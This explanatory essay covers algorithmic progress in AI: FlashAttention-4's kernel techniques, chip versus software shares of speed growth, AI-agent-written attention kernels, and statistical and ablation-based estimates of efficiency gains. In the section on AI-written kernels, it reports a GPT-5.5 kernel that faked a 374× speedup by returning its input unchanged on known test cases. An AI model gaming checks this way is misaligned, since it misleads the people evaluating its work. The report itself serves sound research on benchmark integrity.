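**The software exponential.** GPUs have a special unit that computes powers of two, and programs obtain eˢ by multiplying s by a constant first. Version 4 computes some of these powers on the ordinary multiply-and-add units instead. It splits the exponent x into a whole number n and a fraction f between 0 and 1, so that 2ˣ = 2ⁿ × 2ᶠ. Multiplying by 2ⁿ is easy because the computer stores the power of two of each decimal number in a separate field, and the program only has to add n to that field. For the fraction, it uses a polynomial, with coefficients that the developers give in a blog post, also titled *FlashAttention-4*:

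2ᶠ ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

For x = −1.5, n is −2 and f is 0.5. The polynomial gives 1.4141, and dividing by 4 gives 0.35352, compared with an exact value of 0.35355.

The polynomial's largest error is about 0.009%, roughly 600 times that of the special unit. The difference hardly matters, because the kernel then rounds the result to a 16-bit format, which can introduce an error of 0.39%. After rounding, the two methods agreed to within the last binary digit on 99% of test inputs.

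Version 4 uses the polynomial for only 10–25% of the exponentials because the extra steps take up registers. These are the small stores that hold the numbers a thread is working on, and a kernel that runs out of them slows down sharply. Computing a quarter of the exponentials with the polynomial would still cut the special unit's work from 1,024 to 768 cycles per block.

**Conditional rescaling.** Online softmax rescales its running results at every new maximum, which is more often than preventing overflow requires. Version 4 therefore keeps the old maximum until a new score's exponential is more than 256 times that of the old maximum.

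In the earlier worked example, the scores were 2, 1, 3 and 0, and the maximum rose from 2 to 3 in the second block. Version 4 would keep subtracting 2, so the exponentials would be 1, 0.368, 2.718 and 0.135, which add up to 4.221. The weighted sum of the values would be 104.32, and the output would be 104.32 ÷ 4.221 = 24.71, the same as before, with no rescaling.

**The new pipeline.** Each B200 processor has 256 KB of additional memory, called tensor memory, into which the tensor cores write their results directly. On the H100, those results take up registers, which limits how much work can overlap. Version 4 uses the new memory to process two blocks of 128 queries in alternation:

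1. The tensor cores compute the scores for one block of queries and leave them in tensor memory.
2. A group of 128 threads reads the scores, one row per thread, so each thread can find the maximum of its row without consulting the others.
3. The threads compute the exponentials while the tensor cores work on the other block of queries. The two groups take turns here because they share the special unit.
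4. The threads write the weights back, and the tensor cores start multiplying them by V once three quarters of them are ready.
5. A separate group of threads does any rescaling that is still necessary, so the softmax threads don't have to wait for it.

The bottleneck in the backward pass is instead moving data in and out of fast memory. For a block of the same size, this takes 3,328 cycles, while the five matrix multiplications take 2,560. The B200 lets two processors share one multiplication, with each loading only half of one input. This reduces the memory time to 2,688 cycles, about 5% longer than the multiplications take.

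Some of the improvements don't depend on the B200. Tokens late in a text have more earlier tokens to process, so their blocks take longer. Version 4 starts with the longest blocks, which keeps a few processors from finishing long after the rest. On an H200, a chip very similar to the H100, this ordering alone made ordinary attention 4–8% faster.

Version 4 was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13, but FlashAttention's developers helped Nvidia add the same techniques to later cuDNN releases, which now perform about as well. cuDNN can also be faster for unusual workloads. *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) finds that version 4 is generally slower than cuDNN on longer inputs and when models for spreadsheet-like data apply attention along columns. Version 4 is still the usual open-source reference for attention on the B200, and researchers were using it as a baseline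 in October 2026.

### How much of the growth came from chips

A kernel's speed is the chip's peak throughput times utilisation, so the growth between versions splits into the same two factors.

| | Growth in top speed | Growth in chip's peak | Growth in utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 to 2 | 1.47× | 1.00× | 1.47× |
| Version 2 to 3 | 3.65× | 3.17× | 1.15× |
| Version 3 to 4 | 1.92× | 2.28× | 0.84× |
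| Version 1 to 4 | 10.3× | 7.2× | 1.43× |

On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 85% of the growth in speed from version 1 to version 4, and higher utilisation for about 15%. All of the net gain in utilisation came by 2023, with version 2. Version 4 uses a slightly smaller share of the B200's peak speed than version 2 used of the A100's.

This understates the value of the later kernels, because the old kernel would have left most of the new chips' capacity unused. Dao ran version 2 unchanged on the H100 and got at most 335 TFLOP/s, about a third of peak. Nvidia reports that on the B200, version 4's forward pass is 3.6 times as fast as version 2's for sequences of 32,768 tokens and a head size of 128. If version 4 runs at about 1,600 TFLOP/s in that test, version 2 reaches about 445, or 20% of peak. This is a rough estimate because Nvidia's settings may differ from those that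 produced version 4's top speed.

FlashAttention-2 reaches 73% of the chip's peak speed on the A100, but only about 34% on the H100 and 20% on the B200. It runs roughly twice as fast on the B200 as on the A100, even though the B200's peak is seven times as high.

This gives another way to divide the growth. Attention became 7 times as fast from version 2 on the A100 to version 4 on the B200. The new chip would have made the old kernel 1.9 times as fast, and the new kernel provided the remaining factor of 3.6, or about two thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale. In the first calculation, chips provided all of the growth over the same period. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because peak throughput is only a potential speed, and the second calculation counts making it usable as a gain from the kernel.

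Mixing the two methods overstates the speedup. Multiplying the chips' 7.2-fold growth by version 2's 1.47-fold gain and version 4's 3.6-fold gain gives a 38-fold speedup, but the actual speedup was about tenfold. Most of version 4's gain over version 2 on the B200 makes up for utilisation that version 2 lost on the new chip.

### From a faster kernel to a faster model

Attention is only one part of a language model, so a faster attention kernel speeds up the whole model by less. If attention takes a fraction p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole model becomes faster by a factor of

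1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

If attention takes 30% of a model's running time, doubling its speed makes the whole model run 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.15) = 1.18 times as fast. Even if attention took no time, the model would run only 1.43 times as fast.

Longer texts raise attention's share of the work. Dao counts the operations for training on a text of N tokens as

6 × N × parameters + 12 × layers × width × N²

The second term is attention. The width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. An ordinary Transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so attention takes about N ÷ (6 × width) times as many operations as everything else. The table applies this ratio to a width of 2,048, typical of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the assumption that running time is proportional to the number of operations.

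| Text length in tokens | Attention's share of operations | Speedup of the model if attention runs twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 14% | 1.08× |
| 8,192 | 40% | 1.25× |
| 32,768 | 73% | 1.57× |
| 131,072 | 91% | 1.84× |

In Dao's measurements, version 2 made attention about twice as fast as version 1. Training a 1.3-billion-parameter model was 4% faster with version 2 than with version 1 on texts of about 2,000 tokens, and 29% faster on texts of about 8,000. Compared with training without FlashAttention, version 2 was 1.4 times as fast on the shorter texts and 3.1 times as fast on the longer ones.

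The calculation is approximate. Dao's formula overstates attention's share because it counts the whole table of scores, and a language model needs only about half of it. But attention usually runs less efficiently than the rest of the model, so its share of the time is larger than its share of the operations. The gain is also smaller in wider models, because a model eight times as wide needs texts eight times as long for attention to take up the same share.

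The measured speedup also depends heavily on the baseline. In tests by Dao and colleagues, GPT-2 small took 9.5 days to train with a popular implementation from the company Hugging Face, 4.7 days with Nvidia's more efficient Megatron-LM, and 2.7 days with FlashAttention. FlashAttention was therefore 3.5 times as fast as the Hugging Face implementation but 1.7 times as fast as Megatron-LM. BERT-large, an older language model, reached its target accuracy in 17.4 minutes with FlashAttention, compared with 20.0 minutes for a program that Nvidia had tuned to set a speed record. That gain was only 15%, and it was measured on short texts of 512 tokens.

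### The ceiling on utilisation gains

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that "optimizations" such as FlashAttention can't sustain exponential progress. The category also includes shorter number formats and better ways to divide work among chips. These all have limits, since utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number can't have fewer than one bit. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher and notes that he has no experience of training language models.

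Byrnes accepts that the gains can be large on a fixed set-up. He guesses that optimisation could make a careless first implementation 20 times as fast, and that a further threefold speed-up might still be possible even after many months of work. He rejects the idea that such gains keep compounding by a factor of 10 every two years.

He also argues that much of the work only restores efficiency lost in moving to new hardware. Suppose a company trains at 60% utilisation and then doubles its number of chips. Communication between the chips becomes harder, utilisation falls to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. The company can now do twice as much computation as before, but someone who counts the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and multiplies it by the growth in chips will get a factor of 3.

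The record of large training runs supports him. A commenter on Byrnes's essay lists a utilisation of 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 55% for MegaScale in 2024, and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. The Megatron-LM figure is for a single chip, while the Llama 4 figure is for 32,000. The comparison is loose because the models and number formats differ, but utilisation shows no sign of steady growth, even with Reflection's 21% in 2026 included.

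FlashAttention-4 reaches 71% of the B200's peak speed, so no later kernel can be more than about 1.4 times as fast on the same calculation, with the same chip and number format. If the practical limit is 80–90% of peak, as it is for large matrix multiplications on earlier chips, a later kernel could be only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast.

One reply is that such gains never run out, because each new chip reopens the gap. Another commenter on the essay adds that every change of hardware requires some new optimisation, which makes progress in chips hard to separate from progress in software. This is true, and the estimated fall of version 2 to 20% of peak shows how much speed would be lost if that work stopped. But the gains from closing the gap again don't accumulate, so they are a poor reason to add a yearly growth rate for kernels on top of the growth in chips, even though they are a good reason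 to keep employing kernel engineers.

A stronger reply is that FlashAttention also saves memory, and the ceiling on utilisation doesn't limit that saving. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, training on a single text of 8,192 tokens, standard attention would keep about 137 GB of attention weights for the backward pass, more than the 80 GB on the largest A100. FlashAttention would store about 34 MB in their place. Developers can use the freed memory for longer texts or a larger model.

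Training on longer texts can improve a model as well as make it more useful. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on texts of 4,096 tokens in 3.6 days, while Megatron-LM needed 4.7 days with 1,024 tokens. The longer texts reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.2 to 17.5. They also trained the first Transformer to do better than chance on Path-X, a test in which the model reads an image one pixel at a time and must decide whether a path connects two points. It was right 61.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

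In announcing version 3 on the website of PyTorch, a widely used programming library for AI, FlashAttention's developers say it helped increase the length of text that models can handle from 2,000–4,000 tokens to 128,000 and even a million. They are describing their own work, and other changes also helped, including models whose attention heads share keys and values. Byrnes puts innovations that make long texts possible in a separate category, which he thinks is probably very important but can't quantify.

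The memory argument seems right, but it applies mainly to version 1, because attention's quadratic memory growth can be eliminated only once. Versions 2 to 4 made long texts faster to process without a similar memory saving. FlashAttention therefore looks like one large step in 2022, a substantial improvement in 2023, and then two redesigns to keep it efficient on new chips.

### Attention kernels written by AI systems

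Since 2025, researchers have also used AI systems to write kernels. Attention kernels are a hard test because human experts have already spent years optimizing them.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, let an AI agent at Nvidia, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, work on the forward pass for seven days without human help. The agent could read the B200's documentation and version 4's source code, and test its own kernels for correctness and speed. It explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions of its kernel.

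The best kernel reached 1,668 TFLOP/s, or 74% of peak. When tokens could draw only on earlier text, as in language models, it was 5.0–10.5% faster than version 4 and 0.4–3.5% faster than cuDNN 9.19.1. Without that restriction, it was slightly faster than cuDNN on long texts and about equal on shorter ones. The agent optimised the kernel for the same settings used in the final test, which could exaggerate the gain. But it took the agent only 30 more minutes to adapt the kernel to models whose attention heads share keys and values. The adapted kernel was up to 9.3% faster than version 4 and up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN.

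In *JustGoal* (October 2026), Chen, Peng and colleagues tested how well an agent does with much less help. They told it which calculation to speed up and forbade it to look at the existing code. They gave it no kernel-writing guide or testing software, so it had to write its own tests. The agent ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, again with B200 chips.

| AI-written attention kernel | Speed compared with the best open-source library |
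|---|---|
| JustGoal, forward pass | 0.77× |
| JustGoal, backward pass | 1.14× |
| AVO, forward pass | 1.18× |

All three results come from Chen, Peng and colleagues, who timed the kernels themselves. Their method differs from Nvidia's, which may explain why AVO's lead is larger here. The comparison somewhat favours JustGoal, because the agent wrote a separate kernel for each combination of text length and other settings, while a library has to handle many combinations.

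Speed tests can also reward cheating. Chen, Peng and colleagues cite a kernel by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero. It returned its input unchanged in the known test cases, for an apparent speedup of 374 times. The researchers therefore checked every kernel for correctness before including it in their comparison.

The gains were larger where humans had done less tuning. On Gated DeltaNet, a newer alternative to standard attention, JustGoal's kernels were 2.3 times as fast as the open-source library. This is consistent with mature kernels being close to the hardware's limit. AI agents can't raise that limit, but they may shorten the wait for fast kernels after each new chip. Chen, Ye and colleagues note that version 4 and cuDNN each took months of manual work on the B200. Their agent surpassed both in a week, although it started with version 4's code.

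## Statistical estimates from released models

Kernel speed is easy to test, but the number of operations needed for a given level of performance is harder to track over time because few researchers can afford to retrain both old and new models at full size. Most estimates instead come from statistics on models already released.

For each model, researchers need a release date, an estimate of its training compute and a score on some test. Some then fix a level of performance, as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet's, and track the least compute used to reach it over time. If the first model to reach a certain score used 10²⁴ operations, and the most efficient model two years later used 10²³, the compute required fell tenfold in two years, or 3.2-fold a year.

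Other researchers fit a formula that relates performance to compute and date for all the models at once. This uses far more of the data, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the assumed relationship is right.

### The 2024 study of language models

The best-known estimate comes from a formula. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The scores measure how well each model predicts Wikipedia articles or Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The starting point was a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind had published in 2022:

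L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. The fit determines the constants A, B, α and β.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues then assumed that progress makes each parameter and each token worth more over time. A model from year Y behaves like one from an earlier year Y₀ that had more of both:

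effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here a and b are yearly rates of progress. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so a + b is the yearly rate for compute.

In the preprint's preferred fit, a is about 0.06 and b is 0.90. Each year, a parameter therefore became e^0.06 = 1.06 times as valuable, and a token e^0.90 = 2.46 times. The combined gain is 2.6-fold a year, so the required compute halved every 8.7 months. Repeating the fit on 100 random resamples of the models gave a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3.

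The split between parameters and tokens is unreliable. Across the resamples, one rate tends to rise when the other falls, so only their sum is reasonably stable, and neither rate differs clearly from zero by itself.

Later writers quote different intervals for this study. Epoch AI's 2024 summary gives 5 to 14 months, the preprint's interval after rounding. The abstract of the conference version gives 2 to 22 months. Anson Ho has since explained that the wider interval comes from updated data. It also seems to cover more formulas. In the conference version, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report 6.1 months (interval 3.3 to 11.3) for their preferred formula and 7.5 months (interval 1.7 to 22.5) for all their formulas together, and the abstract's range matches the second interval.

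Halving every 8 months is a 2.8-fold gain per year, and the range of 2 to 22 months corresponds to yearly gains of 64-fold to 1.5-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), citing a 2024 study, gives 2 to 6 times a year, which fits the narrower interval.

The study is also the source of the claim that better algorithms were worth 22,000 times more compute. That figure covers only 2014 to 2023, because 2014 is the year of the earliest model with known training compute. Over those nine years, the pooled estimate of 7.5 months per halving gives 22,000, while halving every 8 months gives about 12,000. Halving every 8 months from 2012 to 2023 would give about 92,000.

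Small differences in the halving time change such totals greatly. Over the same nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400-fold, while 6.1 months gives about 210,000-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues add that they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a total of this size depends heavily on the scale of training.

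The researchers attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data, and the remaining 5–40% to better algorithms.

FlashAttention's speed doesn't count toward these figures, but the benefit of the longer texts it makes practical is counted as algorithmic progress, because the formula has no term for text length. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues roughly calculated that the yearly reduction in loss from longer texts may have been 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress.

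### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Predicting Wikipedia articles is a poor test of what people now use AI for, and newer studies rely on benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming. But models soon reach the top scores on each benchmark, so no single benchmark covers many years.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. It assumes that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. A model that does well on hard benchmarks can then be placed on the same scale as an older model tested only on easy ones. The first GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

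They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

In this formula, b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data, and k for how much capability increases with compute. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

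That result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only twelve models. k is 0.18 for the first generation and 0.20 for the second, which gives yearly gains of 5-fold and 4-fold. For Llama 3.1, k is 0.12 and the gain is 20-fold. A smaller k gives a larger gain because when extra compute adds less capability, it takes more compute to match the same yearly improvement. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out.

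Estimates from the same collection of scores vary with the method. Fitting lines through the models that used the least compute to reach each of ten capability levels gives a median efficiency gain of 10-fold a year. Fitting capability to compute and date together gives 20-fold. Estimating k from all models at once gives only 2.7-fold, but this is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, and the method attributes the gains from both to compute.

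Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI lists two further estimates from 2025. Aaron Scher drew lines on a graph and found a median gain of 16-fold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker fitted a formula and found a 3-fold gain. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments will still be able to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3- to 60-fold. The upper figure comes from Scher's work.

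*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used the largest sample, 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. It related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its compute, its release period and the company that made it. This separates progress shared by the whole field from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress between the earliest period (to September 2023) and the latest (from July 2024) had the same effect as using 7.5 times more compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year.

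| Source | Data | Method | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023 | Formula | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks | Formula, with k from Llama models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Same collection | Lines on a graph | 10× | 2–400× across levels |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Same collection | Compute and date fitted together | 20× | 7–40× |
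| Scher | Models from 2023–2025 | Lines on a graph | 16× | 2–200× around a personal guess of 20× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Released models | Formula | 3× | 2–40× |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025 | Formula with company effects | about 3.5× | none given |

The intervals aren't strictly comparable, since some are statistical and others are personal judgements. The figures also measure slightly different things. Mertens and colleagues left out nearly all reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, while several other estimates include some of the gain from these models.

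Ho's own best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This guess covers all training, including post-training, which the other estimates mostly leave out because companies publish little about how much compute they use for it. Ho says the guess might change from one day to the next.

One simple comparison gives a lower figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, a model from 2020, but does far better on a widely used knowledge test. Ho calculates that the difference implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

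The 2024 figure is still used despite the newer work. In October 2026, Tadepalli used a halving time of 8.4 months for language models and 9 months (interval 4 to 25 months) for image recognition.

### Sources of error

Drawing lines on a graph is the more transparent method, but each line has very few points. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate a gain of 3-fold a year for models with capabilities between 0.9 and 1.2, and 400-fold for those between 1.2 and 1.5. One of Scher's lines gives about 30,000-fold. It is hard to believe that progress was a hundred times faster at one level of capability than at the next.

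Estimates of progress based on a single pair of models can be far too high. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year. The fivefold gap mostly reflects the difference between the two companies, rather than a saving that the whole field discovered in July 2025.

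This problem is worse when compute is undisclosed. Leading companies often don't publish how much they used, so researchers rely on outside estimates. Someone who looks for the model that used the least compute at each performance level will tend to pick models whose compute was underestimated, and a single bad estimate can change the slope of a whole trend line. Formulas are less affected by these errors because they use every model. Mertens and colleagues took compute estimates for 16 models from one website, and their main conclusions held when they excluded those models.

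The formula in the 2024 study treats all developers as equally good in any given year, which is clearly false. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out how this assumption affects the result. For training data, the yearly rate of progress is how fast the loss falls over time with the amount of data fixed, divided by β, the effect of more data on the loss.

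The fit doesn't include the quality of developers' methods. If developers with better methods also train on more data, the effect of the methods is attributed to the data, so the estimate of β is too large and progress looks slower than it was. But developers with better methods may instead save money by getting competitive results with less data. That would make the estimate of β too small and progress look faster than it was.

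Whitfill simulated both cases using the amounts of data and dates from the 2024 study and setting the true rate at 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% when the correlation between quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

The published rate may be too high. β was about 0.37 in experiments that kept the method fixed, but 0.04 in the 2024 fit. Since the rate has β in its denominator, Whitfill's first guess is that the study overstated progress by a factor of nine. This factor applies to the exponent b, which would be about 0.1 instead of 0.9, so a token would become 10% more valuable each year instead of 146%. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

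Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had noticed the gap themselves and attributed it to the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² operations, and within most of that range a high and a low value of β fit about equally well. This is a plausible defence of the low value, but it also means that the data can't determine β precisely, and the estimated rate of progress depends directly on β.

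The newer evidence confirms that companies differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues found that DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was 60 times as efficient. Models from the same company also vary widely. Adjusted for release date, a model near the top of its company's range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom, a gap equal to about three years of shared progress at 3.5-fold a year.

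Mertens and colleagues also found a hint that makers of larger models are less efficient, a pattern that would make the older estimates too high. But the result isn't statistically significant, so it's still unclear whether those estimates are too high or too low.

If developers tune their models to particular tests, scores and measured efficiency rise faster than general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing nine recent benchmarks that leading companies advertise with ten that they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the advertised ones. The best models gain about 0.55 units a year, so this is less than three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size.

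That is only partly reassuring. A company that trains its models on mathematics problems in general will raise their scores on both advertised and unadvertised mathematics tests, so comparing the two would not reveal this training.

None of these problems makes fast progress unlikely. Both methods usually give a several-fold gain a year, and even the low estimates are above the 1.7-fold a year that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition. Whitfill's correction is the main reason to doubt this conclusion, because applied in full it would reduce the 2024 estimate to almost nothing. It would matter much less for the 6-fold estimate, where k comes from models with the same recipe, or for the work of Mertens and colleagues, who estimate company effects separately.

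### Better data and distillation

The 2024 formula can't tell better data from better use of the same data, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge.

One of their examples shows how large the effect of better data can be. Researchers trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters twice, on the same amount of text each time. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to the mix lowered its perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59. In the 2024 study, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so by its formula, the new mix would count as nearly four years of progress, even though it involved no new algorithm. The example is extreme because training on Wikipedia is especially helpful for predicting Wikipedia articles.

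The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the measured progress is of this kind. In Ho's account of the argument in the essay for Epoch AI, developers used to train on web pages with little filtering. Now they process their data heavily, and much of it is synthetic text that other models wrote to teach particular skills. Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and on practice tasks for their models. Surge AI, a data supplier, has reported revenue of over $1 billion.

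Model designs have changed less than one would expect from the estimates. GPT-2 came out in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3 followed almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. It uses a mixture of experts, a different form of attention and a different way of encoding word order, but it is still a Transformer, and it is hard to see how such changes could add up to a factor of a million.

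Distillation can produce large gains without any improvement in the underlying method. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with only 3% as much training compute. This looks like a 33-fold gain if researchers leave out the compute used to train BERT.

Statistics on released models can also overstate savings by leaving out some of the compute. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing. The required compute fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate it, so much of the saving comes from not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

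Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved 5-fold a year with known distilled models included and 6-fold without them, so known distillation can't explain the fast rate. The test is limited because companies rarely say how they trained a model. For example, OpenAI may have distilled its reasoning model o3 partly from GPT-4.5, and many recent models learned from unknown amounts of synthetic text.

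Ho finds Millidge's view plausible, pointing out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. But Ho isn't convinced that data explains everything, and thinks gains that grow with scale also matter. The evidence that data plays a large role is mostly indirect, since none of these estimates comes from varying the data while keeping the method fixed.

A company that wants to match an existing model cheaply can count savings from distillation like any others. But an estimate that includes those savings is too high for forecasting how far the best models will advance.

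### The assumption of a constant rate

Most of the yearly rates come from formulas that assume steady improvement. The 2024 formula uses one value of a and one value of b for all years, so it produces a smooth exponential curve even if progress was uneven. People still often cite these estimates as evidence of a steady trend. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says algorithmic efficiency has improved steadily and exponentially over the last decade, and mentions a recent estimate of 6-fold a year.

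A single jump, with no other progress, could produce a good fit and a rate like the one in the 2024 study. Suppose the compute needed for some level of performance stays constant for five years, falls 1,000-fold in a day, and then stays constant for another five years. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced measurements on a logarithmic scale would show efficiency improving 2.8-fold a year, which means the compute needed halves every 8 months. The line would account for 75% of the variation.

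*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method for estimating algorithmic progress to the Solow residual in economics. Economists calculate how much of a country's growth comes from more workers and more capital, and attribute the rest to technology. AI researchers similarly attribute to algorithms whatever progress compute can't explain. This remainder includes every error in the estimated effect of compute, and it doesn't show when an improvement arrived or what caused it.

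The usual formulas also assume that an improvement saves the same share of compute at every scale. If newer methods save a larger share in larger training runs, growth in compute will raise measured efficiency even in years without new ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, progress would eventually stop if compute stopped growing.

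Data on released models can't settle whether the effect of scale changes over time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried formulas in which it does, and these predicted the performance of held-out models about as well as the version in which it stays constant. Mertens and colleagues found that the effect of compute grew slightly between periods, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Their results for models from major developers hint at a larger difference. Converting the published coefficients into compute gives shared progress of about 50-fold for the larger half of these models and less than 2-fold for the smaller half. Each half contains only 61 models, so the difference could easily be noise, but if it is real, an average over all sizes would hide it.

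A few tests do allow the rate to change. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted one rate of progress before a dividing year and another after it, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was slightly faster after the dividing year in every case, but the difference was large only for 2017, when the Transformer was introduced. They concluded there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and noted that a smaller one might not show up in their data.

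They also estimated the Transformer's own contribution by adding a term for it to the formula. This contribution was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of all the progress from 2014 to 2023, or nearly two years of progress. When they excluded Transformers, the remaining data were too sparse to show whether there had been any progress.

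Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for a more recent change. The best models gained 0.35 units of capability per year before April 2024 and 0.69 per year afterwards. This is weak evidence that algorithmic progress sped up, because the capability scores also reflect growth in compute. And when the researchers ran the same test on artificial data with no acceleration, they still detected one 38% of the time on average.

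Mertens and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on timing because they estimate each period separately instead of fitting a trend line. Compared with models from the period ending in September 2023, those from the next nine months were about 7.8 times as efficient, and those from the nine months after that were 7.5 times as efficient, so the entire estimated gain came in the first step. Among major developers alone, efficiency rose to 1.5 times and then 2.2 times the baseline, but neither figure is statistically distinguishable from no progress. The margins of error in the full sample are wide enough to allow for a further doubling in the last period, so these results show neither that progress stalled nor that it was steady.

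## Controlled experiments that remove one innovation at a time

Experiments avoid many of the problems with data on released models, because the same researchers train every model and can change one thing at a time. Differences between companies, which led to Whitfill's correction, can't distort the result. Experiments can also show which innovations produced the gains. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the estimated 22,000-fold gain this way, but their experiments on small models accounted for less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest seems to come from two changes that save more compute in larger training runs.

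### Small models with one part changed

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace part of a system to see how much worse it gets. They started from a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, trained on web pages. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, retuned the learning rate (the size of the parameter adjustments), and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss is about as uncertain as if it were choosing the next token from 200 equally likely ones, so these models are very weak.

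| Component of the modern model | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding, used in 2017 | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU, a simpler function | 1.17× |
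| RMSNorm, a method of rescaling | LayerNorm, an older method | 1.09× |
| Current schedule for shrinking the adjustments | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

No single change doubled efficiency, and combined changes helped less than their individual gains implied. When the researchers reverted four parts of the model at once (the rescaling, the encoding of word order, the function inside each layer and the schedule), the individual gains implied a 3.55-fold difference, but the modern model was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern model with an LSTM, the leading design for language modelling before 2017. Multiplying the individual gains gave a predicted factor of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

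These combined figures come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Comparing single training runs instead gives 2.7 for the older-style Transformer and 5.9 for the LSTM. Both methods give less than the product, but their figures differ, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

A likely reason is that the parts of a modern model suit one another. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Similarly, an old component can perform worse in a new model than it did in its original one, so swapping it back in makes its replacement look more valuable than it is. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will probably overstate the total.

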